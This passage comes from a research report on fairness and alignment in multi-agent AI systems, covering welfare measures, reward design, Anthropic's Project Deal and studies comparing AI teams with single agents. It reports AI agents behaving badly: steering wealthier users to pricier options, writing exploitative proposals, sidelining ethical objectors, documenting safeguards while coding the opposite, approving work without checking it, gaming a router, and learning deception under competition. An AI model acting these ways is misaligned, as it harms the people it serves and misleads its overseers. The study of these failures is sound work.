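|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum: add the payoffs | 12 | 11 | (10, 2) |
| Minimum: take the lowest payoff | 2 | 5 | (6, 5) |
| Nash product: multiply the payoffs | 20 | 30 | (6, 5) |
| Gini coefficient: lower is more equal | 0.33 | 0.05 | (6, 5) |

The sum counts a unit of payoff the same whoever gets it. The minimum counts only the worst-off party, an idea that *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) links to the philosopher John Rawls. The Nash product, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, lies between the two. It depends on proportional changes, so it rises when payoffs move from (10, 2) to (6, 5), which cuts the first principal's payoff by 40% but raises the second's by 150%.

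The Gini coefficient is an index of inequality. For n parties with payoffs u₁, …, uₙ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ uᵢ).

The index is 0 when everyone gets the same and 1 − 1/n when one party gets everything. It ignores how much there is to share, so (1, 1) gets a perfect score although both principals would prefer either of the other agreements. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) describes two ways to address this. Engineers can use a welfare function that already favours equality or combine a separate index with the total.

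The scores also depend on how one measures payoffs. If the second principal's payoffs are in a unit a third as large, the agreements become (10, 6) and (6, 15). The minimum is then 6 in both, and the second agreement has the higher sum. It also still has the higher Nash product, because the change of unit multiplies both products by 3. But the Nash product depends on where zero is set. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, it is 1 for mutual cooperation (−1 × −1) and 4 for mutual defection (−2 × −2). If payoffs are instead measured as gains over the worst possible result, −3, the products are 4 and 1. In a negotiation, the natural zero is what each party would have without a deal.

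When chance affects the outcome, expected and actual payoffs can give different pictures of fairness. If a coin toss decides which of two agents gets 10 and which gets 0, the lower expected payoff is 5, but the lower actual payoff is always 0. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for applying the welfare function to expected payoffs. That suits agents that deal with each other many times, because luck evens out. For a one-time deal, such as a house sale, an assessor should look at the actual results too.

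### Training on the sum or on a welfare function

The simplest way to train a group is to give every agent the same reward, usually the sum of everyone's payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a common payoff gives the group an unambiguous objective. But the engineers chose that objective in advance, and an agent trained to maximize the sum will accept payoffs of (10, 2) even if its own principal gets the 2. Greedy partners can also exploit such agents, as in the negotiation games of Piche and colleagues.

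Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained agents to maximize the sum of the logarithms of their expected payoffs, which also maximizes the Nash product. This objective gives more weight to agents with low payoffs. If two agents have payoffs of 10 and 2, a small gain counts five times as much when it goes to the second agent.

They compared this objective with the plain sum in Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. An agent cannot clean and harvest at the same time. Seven agents trained on the logarithmic objective collected about 120 apples per game, in similar shares. When trained on the plain sum, the group collected only about 40, and two agents did the harvesting. The Gini coefficient was then near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

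Training on the sum therefore produced a lower sum. Xu and colleagues explain that each agent received rewards from the others' apples whatever it did itself, so it learned little about its own actions. This is a problem with using the sum as a training signal and does not make it a bad measure of results. The comparison covers only one game, with plentiful apples, and they did not try the newest methods for training on the sum.

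Even with logarithms, groups did worst when agents cared fully about others, a weight of 1. They collected the most when each agent gave the others' log payoffs a weight of 0.7. A formula from the same paper gives the weight at which mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, with 4 added to every payoff so that the logarithms exist, this weight is log(4/3)/log(3), or about 0.26. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium for every weight up to 1, so agents may still learn to defect.

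### Adding an aversion to inequality

An older approach leaves each agent with its own reward and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If agent i's own reward is rᵢ and there are N agents, its adjusted reward is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

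where both sums run over the other agents j. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, a simple model of envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, a simple model of guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 and its partner gets −3, so its adjusted reward is −3β. Cooperating would give it −1, so cooperation is a best response to cooperation if β is at least ⅓. Against a defector, cooperating gives −3 − 3α and defecting gives −2, so envy only makes cooperation less attractive.

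In longer games, agents collect rewards at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared agents' running totals, in which older rewards gradually count for less, and let every agent see everyone's total. They tested groups of five in Cleanup and in Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples and greedy picking can wipe them out. Agents could also fine each other, which reduced the reward of the agent imposing the fine by 1 and its target's by 50.

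Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning and the group collected far more than ordinary learners did. But most of the group needed the guilt term, because agents without it could exploit those with it. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could stop overpicking by fining the others, although the group lost a great deal to fines. The benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, which suggests that the penalties work as an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

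Envy can also lead agents to prefer outcomes that are worse for everyone. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, the second assistant in the earlier negotiation would value (10, 2) at 2 − 5 × 8 = −38 and prefer (1, 1). The method also requires access to everyone's rewards, which competing companies are unlikely to share. Xu and colleagues add that many such reward adjustments suit only one environment and encourage fairness from moment to moment rather than over the whole game.

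### Giving each agent the right credit

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent's behaviour contributed to a result. When agents share a reward, an agent can do nothing useful and still receive what the others earned, so it has little reason to improve. Rewarding only the agent whose work the group used trains agents to get their work selected rather than to improve the group's result.

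*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies groups of language models in which each model answers a question and a program called a router picks one answer. In the paper's example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. Agent 1's *marginal contribution* is the group's average reward minus what the group would earn on average if it always used agent 2's answer.

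| Who is correct | Group's average reward | Agent 1's average reward if only the selected agent gets paid | Agent 1's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are correct, agent 1 earns 0.8 although the group would do just as well without it. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 usually displaces the right answer but receives no penalty. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this winner-take-all signal trains each agent to maximise its own expected reward from being selected. The resulting bias equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors. An agent can therefore gain by making the router more likely to select its answers, without making them more accurate. The bias disappears if the router's choice does not depend on the content of the answers.

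A shared reward has no such bias, but it is noisy because each agent's reward also reflects the others' luck. Engineers can reduce the noise by subtracting what the group would have earned without the agent. This doesn't change the average direction of training, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's own answer.

Ben-Gal and Tong tested these signals on school mathematics problems, using copies of a small Llama model. With three agents, no signal was clearly better. With nine, agents trained on a contribution signal beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, 4 of 10 agents on the shared reward collapsed, compared with none on the contribution signal. The contribution signal's lead over winner-take-all was uncertain, but this experiment used a router that picked at random, which removes the bias. In all eight small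 simulated systems where they could calculate training exactly, winner-take-all ended below the shared reward.

An agent's marginal contribution is the amount the group would lose without it, which is not the same as its fair share. Suppose a planner and a solver earn 10 together and nothing apart. Removing either one loses 10, so their marginal contributions add up to 20, more than the 10 they have to divide. The *Shapley value* instead averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join, which gives each agent 5. Both numbers measure an agent's part in producing the result. How much each agent's principal should receive is a separate decision, and it matters most when the agents bargain with each other.

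### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people have agents of different quality. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

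Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. In one of the all-Opus markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people later exchanged the goods. Nobody learned which market was real until after a survey.

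Because the same people and goods appeared in all four markets, Anthropic could separate the effect of the model from differences between participants. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each effect is about a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

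The utilitarian sum stays the same however the price divides the gains from a trade. Suppose an item is worth $10 to its seller and $30 to its buyer. At a price of $20, each gains $10. At $25, the seller gains $15 and the buyer $5. The sum is $20 either way, but the minimum falls from $10 to $5 and the Nash product from 100 to 75.

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When shown both sets of purchases and sales, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

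Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but the survey evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Seventeen out of 28 participants is 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 78%, so many may have recognised the better results. Averaging the fairness ratings can also hide complaints, because deals rated 2 and 6 average 4. Even so, anyone who relied on the survey would have missed a price difference that the transaction records show clearly.

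The participants were volunteers from the firm that made both models, and they traded second-hand goods with colleagues for small sums. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The price estimates use completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was better at finding promising trades. The experiment shows that unequal agents can produce unequal prices among people who feel fairly treated, but it does not show how large the difference would be in rents or salaries.

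Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, measured results better. Participants ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check how well each agent represented its principal. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals.

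### Stronger agents do not always get more

In *Project Deal*, people with the better model got better prices. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when nine models bargained over cars, electronics and houses, but the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. These models are now old, so the size of the differences may have changed.

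A stronger model's advantage is less reliable when the two sides use models from different companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew what demand to expect. When two models from the same company negotiated, the buyer got 40% of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model did worst as a seller against the other companies' strongest models, keeping 27% of the gain.

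More capable models did avoid outright losses more reliably. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest never. A company that lets a weak model sign contracts should check automatically that each one is profitable.

Instructions mattered much more in Liang and Xu's study than in *Project Deal*, where telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Liang and Xu used prompts to tell both agents how patient each side was, expressed as a number. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains. The two results do not conflict, because giving both sides this number is a very different instruction from telling an agent to be tough.

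A capable agent may also use what it knows against its principal. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) gave 13 agents access to personal information such as users' emails and asked them to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made identical requests. Some did so even when told to find the cheapest option. More capable models were no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. Hiding financial details largely removed the difference, but hiding other details could increase it by up to 40% for insurance.

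*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents: providing a basic service for everyone and matching agents with others of similar ability. Liang and Xu's results suggest that matching by ability alone would not be enough, because equally capable models from different companies can still divide the gains unevenly.

### Bias in groups of deciding agents

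When several agents jointly make a decision about a person, the outcome for that person can depend on how the agents influence each other. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three language models discuss whether a bank customer was a high credit risk, or whether a person earned more than $50,000. They formed 20 different groups from ten models and compared each group's decisions with those its members made alone. One measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between men and women.

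| Group (income task) | Each model alone | After discussion, two formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its members. Across all groups, discussion usually reduced bias slightly. The median change in the accuracy gap was a 3% fall on income and an 8% fall on credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap rose by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit. The difference in precision (called PPV earlier) rose roughly tenfold in the worst 1% of income comparisons.

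The income test used only 488 people, of whom perhaps 160 were women, so three changed decisions about women could move the accuracy gap by almost 0.02, about the difference between the first group and its most biased member. A tenfold increase is also easier to reach when the starting gap is very small. The study covers only two datasets and one attribute, gender. It gives good reason to test a group as a whole, because the members' separate scores did not predict the group's bias, but it doesn't establish how often discussion does serious harm.

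### What to log

Satisfaction surveys cannot replace outcome measures, because people rarely know what a better agent would have got them. The share of negotiations that end in a deal is also a poor measure of how well agents serve their principals. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 openly available models on simulated refunds, bills and sales, and 48% of the agreements the models reached broke at least one duty to the principal, such as keeping a secret or asking for approval.

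Liu measures an agent's success as

(v − r)/(v* − r),

where v is the value of the agreement, r is the worst the principal would accept, and v* is the best that a faithful agent could have achieved. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a good agent could have got $60. An agent that sells it for $45 scores 0.25, however pleased the seller is. In Liu's simulation, a carefully programmed agent averaged 0.70, and adding one sentence that revealed its principal's limit cut this to 0. The simulated opponent always exploited that information, which current models often fail to do.

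*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also recommends recording how agents behave, since they can reach similar results with different strategies. An operator could keep the following records.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each principal's limit and preferences, collected before the agent starts | How much of the possible gain the principal received |
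| The model, role and instructions on each side | Whether some people regularly face stronger agents |
| Every negotiation, including failed ones, and how long it took | Missed deals and costly delays |
| What the agent disclosed and which approvals it sought | Breaches of duty that a good price can hide |
| Replays of the same case with the models swapped | The effect of the agent, apart from the people and goods |
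| Results for identical requests from richer and poorer users | Whether the agent steers people by wealth |
| Each agent's answer before a group discussion, and the final decision | Whether discussion added bias |

The operator can then calculate the sum, minimum, Nash product and Gini coefficient from each principal's total gains over, say, a year. Totals matter because small losses add up. Someone who overpays by $2.45 on each of 200 purchases loses $490, though no single purchase looks unfair.

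Surveys are still useful for learning whether people wanted what their agents bought. In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned, a mistake that price records would not have revealed.

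## Telling a fault in the agent from a fault in the group

When a group of agents produces a bad outcome, an assessor can decide what to repair by imagining each agent replaced with one that does exactly what its principal wants, with everything else the same. If the outcome would then have been good, the fault lies in an agent, and better training may fix it. If not, the fault lies in how the agents interact. For example, two delivery robots might block a doorway. If one ignored an instruction to give way, its maker can correct it. If both obeyed an instruction to wait until the other had passed, making them more obedient would not clear the doorway.

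### Control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues make this question precise with *delegation games*. A delegation game has two payoff tables for the same actions, one for the agents and one for their principals, who do not act. The alignment and capability scores described earlier measure *control*, how well each agent serves its own principal. Sourbut and colleagues add two scores for *cooperation*, how well the agents work together.

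*Collective alignment* measures how similar the agents' preferences are. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 in a zero-sum game. *Collective capability* measures the agents' average payoff against two benchmarks. For agents that make no individual mistakes, it is 0 if they do no better than the worst Nash equilibrium and 1 if they reach the best average payoff available.

In the prisoner's dilemma with faithful agents, the scores are as follows.

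| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 for both agents |
| Individual capability | 1 for both agents |
| Collective alignment | about 0.05 |
| Collective capability | 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the principals' loss that has a separate part for each kind of fault. Here the parts for misaligned agents and for individual mistakes are both zero. The part for cooperation is

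(1 − collective capability) × (best average payoff − average payoff at the worst equilibrium) = (1 − 0) × (−1 − (−2)) = 1.

The whole loss therefore comes from the agents' failure to cooperate. With other payoffs, the loss can be close to the maximum possible. If mutual cooperation pays 99 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 100 while its partner gets 0, two faithful agents still defect, and each loses 98 of the 99 points it would have earned if both had cooperated.

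However, a large loss can come from small faults in the agents, so it does not by itself show that the group is at fault. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games perfect agents would all get their best result, but agents that each fall slightly short of a best response can end up close to the worst. A low collective capability score also does not identify the remedy. The measure does not specify whether agents cooperate through communication, binding commitments or institutions, so the remedy may be to change the rules rather than the agents.

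Alignment is fairly easy to estimate from examples of what each party prefers, but capability is harder. Someone who has only seen agents work together cannot tell how well each would do alone, and the reverse is also true. An assessor therefore needs to observe the same agents both alone and together.

### The same model, alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten of the tasks were to write a consulting proposal for a client whose most profitable option would hurt people. These ten were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. Team members had roles such as research director or cost analyst and discussed the task by email, and one member wrote the proposal. The single agent also received a list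 of roles and was told to simulate the discussion. AI graders gave each proposal separate scores from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. They judged ethics by principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

One client was a bank that earned most from low-income customers who kept refinancing their loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed a financial health programme instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team running the same model proposed to seek out customers in low-income postcodes, offer them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle, and prepare documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

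Across the ten consulting tasks, single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals receive high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They judged what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so the ratings don't show how much people would have disagreed with each other.

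The other two tasks needed no grader. In one, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. In the other, they built software to recommend news articles, where false stories tended to attract more views. Opus 4.1 teams missed more sepsis cases and recommended more misinformation than single agents.

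### Where the teams went wrong

Shen and colleagues looked for explanations in the transcripts and point first to the division of work. An agent assigned only financial projections prepared them without considering whom the plan would hurt, while an agent working alone saw the whole problem. Some agents also ignored emails that raised ethical objections and then left the objectors out of later messages. Others added a caveat to a harmful proposal that an agent working alone would have rejected.

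In one news run, an agent wrote documentation saying the system would limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. This looks more like a coordination error than a choice of profit over truth, since it is not clear that any agent was aiming for the result. Training each agent to give more weight to avoiding misinformation might not have prevented it, but having one agent check the finished ranking against the documentation could have.

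Shen and colleagues compared 90 consulting teams that differed in size, hierarchy and patterns of contact. They found that the agents' instructions affected ethics more than the team's structure, which seemed to matter little. Adding even a few agents instructed to ignore ethics lowered a team's ethics score without a matching gain in business value.

### Better models close some gaps but not others

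If the fault lay only in the agents, a better-aligned model should close the gap between single agents and teams. Shen and colleagues tested five models from 2025. The figures below use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Ethics of teams compared with single agents |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lower by 0.48 on consulting, 0.14 on news and 0.15 on sepsis |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Lower by 0.05 on consulting, 0.14 on news and 0.01 on sepsis |
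| Claude Sonnet 4 | Lower, with gaps about as large as for Opus 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | No general gap, because single agents scored low too |
| GPT-5-Mini | No general gap, but teams did worse work because agents often failed to send emails correctly |

Anthropic had tested the newer model, Opus 4.5, specifically for safe behaviour as an agent. With it, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared on consulting and sepsis. On news, both became more careful by about 0.21, so the gap did not change. The teams' advantage in business value on consulting also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06, which suggests that much of that advantage had come from proposing things a single agent would not. Some Opus 4.5 teams still wrote very unethical proposals in two scenarios, so a small average gap does not rule out bad runs.

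The GPT results are harder to interpret, because OpenAI did not train those models on Claude's principles. Shen and colleagues again found differences in only some scenarios when they used a second set of criteria based on OpenAI's published specification.

A follow-up with newer models makes steady improvement look less likely. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the same two software problems, using teams of one project manager and eight coders. For the sepsis problem, they asked for software that would catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of them, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to miss at least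 one of the two targets.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result from single-agent tests or from a team's result on the other task.

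Both studies use the single agent's behaviour as the standard of good behaviour. The gap measures how far a team departs from what the same model does alone, which may differ from how far the team departs from what the principal wants. For sepsis the standard is easy to defend, since a missed case can kill, but the client also asked for low costs, and software that treats almost everyone does not meet that request.

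### Review and responsibility

Extra agents do not always catch each other's mistakes. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, each coder needed another coder's approval, but approvers tended to run the existing tests and accept the work. One agent approved a ranking method that promoted misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested review by giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review each other, or having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three arrangements with instructions to check the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped on sepsis with only some models.

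In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the finished system, then made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On sepsis, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On news, teams came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They used an AI model to search the transcripts for three behaviours: testing the finished system on real data, noticing harm, and trying to fix it. On sepsis, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams across the five models. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. But the labelling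 model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On news, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Since the safety lead and the document worked without any change to the model, at least part of the fault lay in how the teams divided responsibility. Whether the coders were also at fault depends on what their developer wanted. A coder that notices a dangerous result outside its task and leaves it alone may be following its instructions. Developers often want agents to stay within their task, because an agent that rewrites other people's work can also do harm.

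All the agents in these teams worked towards a shared goal. The experiments show that good behaviour may not carry over from one agent to a team, but they do not show what happens when agents have rival goals or conflicting instructions.

### When a group misses what one agent would find

Groups can also fail without any ethical trade-off. In a *hidden profile* task, the shared facts favour the wrong option, and each member knows only some of the facts that would correct the mistake. Suppose four agents choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three minor points in favour of the first candidate, and each knows a different, much stronger point in favour of the second. If they mainly discuss the three points they all know, they hire the wrong person.

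Anthropic ran 400 such decisions with each of several Claude models, in groups of four that discussed two options and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models chose it 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

The agents had no reason to want the wrong answer, so this is a failure of collective capability. But Mythos 5 groups did much better than groups of other models, which shows that better agents can reduce such a failure. This is in some tension with Anthropic's broader conclusion that neither greater intelligence nor individual alignment naturally leads to coordination, although even Mythos 5 groups did worse than one informed agent.

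Just making agents quicker to believe a lone dissenter would not be a safe fix. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave agents reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and the agents that trusted too readily made worse decisions. An agent has to judge when a dissenter deserves trust, and the rest of the group can help, for example by keeping a record of who has been reliable.

### Does individual alignment suffice?

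Several researchers conclude that people must judge alignment for the group as a whole. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, describe agents that deliver aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four want to deliver the aid, but each government prefers to help its own citizens first and the company prefers cheap routes. Agents that serve their principals well may therefore still neglect the people in greatest need. Carichon and colleagues would call such agents aligned only if their joint work also respected everyone's values and human well-being.

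*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the order in which agents speak can greatly change a group's decision, even when every agent is told to follow the same standards. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann concludes more generally that alignment does not "compose", so developers have to establish it again for each team, and again when teams meet institutions and the public.

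Some of this evidence is based on a different meaning of alignment. De Marzo and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let copies of one language model influence each other's choice between two opinions. They call the group misaligned when conformity leads it away from the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split. That is a useful finding about conformity, but the opinion a model prefers by default may not be the one its principal wants. The effect also depended on the model. One question produced misaligned groups with a Gemma model but not with Llama 3.1 8B.

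The main objection is that better agents might still be enough. As Großmann concedes, none of these studies started with agents known to be perfectly aligned, so working in a team may just expose flaws that tests of single agents miss. Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 on consulting and sepsis, which supports this view, but the large sepsis gap with Mythos Preview counts against expecting newer models to solve the problem by themselves.

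Two earlier examples show that perfect individual alignment is not always enough. It can fall short when agents serve different principals, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and even when they share a goal, as with the two assistants choosing a message format. It is still an open question how much of the harm in real teams better agents would prevent.

Answering the question also requires defining "aligned" in advance. If people call an agent misaligned whenever its group does badly, a group of aligned agents does well by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Großmann argues that alignment should be judged by what the principal intended and what was knowable at the time, not by how things turned out.

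In a decisive experiment, researchers would first write down what each agent must do, including about harm outside its own task. They would then train equally skilled versions of one model to follow this standard to different degrees, and run each version alone and in teams on the same tasks. If the gap between solo and team results vanished on every task as the agents followed the standard more closely, better agents would be enough for teams of that kind. If the gap persisted even when every agent's actions all met the standard, the fault would lie in the group. The comparison of Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 comes closest so far, but those models differ in skill as well as alignment. The experiment would also need many runs. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times, and 30 runs without a serious failure would still be compatible with a true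 failure rate of almost 10%.

An assessor with one failed system can change one thing at a time and rerun the case several times, which takes less work.

| Change | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| Replace one agent with a better one that sees only what the first one saw | That agent was at least partly at fault |
| Give every agent all the facts | The group shared information badly |
| Make one agent responsible for the whole result, with power to change it | The group divided responsibility badly |
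| Let the agents make commitments they cannot break | The rules prevented useful cooperation |

More than one change may fix a failure, because the failure can require both a careless agent and a group that does not catch the mistake. The assessor should then compare how well each change works on other tasks. Switching to Opus 4.5, for example, almost closed the gap on the sepsis task but did not change it on the news task.

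## Testing agents that compete or receive conflicting instructions

Unlike members of a team, agents that work for rival sellers, or for colleagues who have given contradictory orders, do not share a goal. To test them, an assessor has to set up the rivalry or conflict on purpose and compare the same agents' results with and without it.

### Building the test

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether its sales agent will start making false claims once it competes with other agents. The test needs

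- a baseline in which the agent sells alone, since it may make false claims even without a rival;
- groups of different sizes and mixes, including copies of the agent, other companies' agents and some that behave badly;
- many complete runs of each arrangement, because agents in the same run influence each other, so a thousand messages from one run are not a thousand independent observations;
- separate scores for success and harm.

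*Agent Bazaar* (2026) tested whether a price war would bankrupt five simulated firms selling the same product for a year. Either none, one, three or all five of the firms ran inside software designed to keep the market stable. Each combination had only three runs, and three runs without a bankruptcy would rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

Giving more agents safety instructions does not always reduce harmful group behaviour. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, varied how many agents in groups of ten had such instructions. Increasing the number lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English conversations but raised it in Japanese ones. The Japanese result did not hold for every model, so an operator should run tests with the models and languages it will use.

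Tests need separate scores for success and harm because one can change without the other. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), GPT-5 agents deceived more heavily when their instructions explicitly allowed it, but they did not win more often, so an operator that tracked only wins would have missed the change.

### Competition during training

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train a model to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote product pitches, election campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material.

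For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the message the majority preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items in each market and had GPT-4o flag harmful messages. "Disinformation" here meant any number or statistic that was not in the source.

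The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43, 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41, 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01, 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45, 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97, 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41, 6.41 |
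| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69, 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24, 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97, 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64, 5.53 |

The headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, while its posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model. The increase in disinformation is too large to put down to chance, but Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation, from about 9 sales pitches to 15, could easily be chance. El and Zou graded the messages three times, but repeated grading does not measure how much a second training run would differ.

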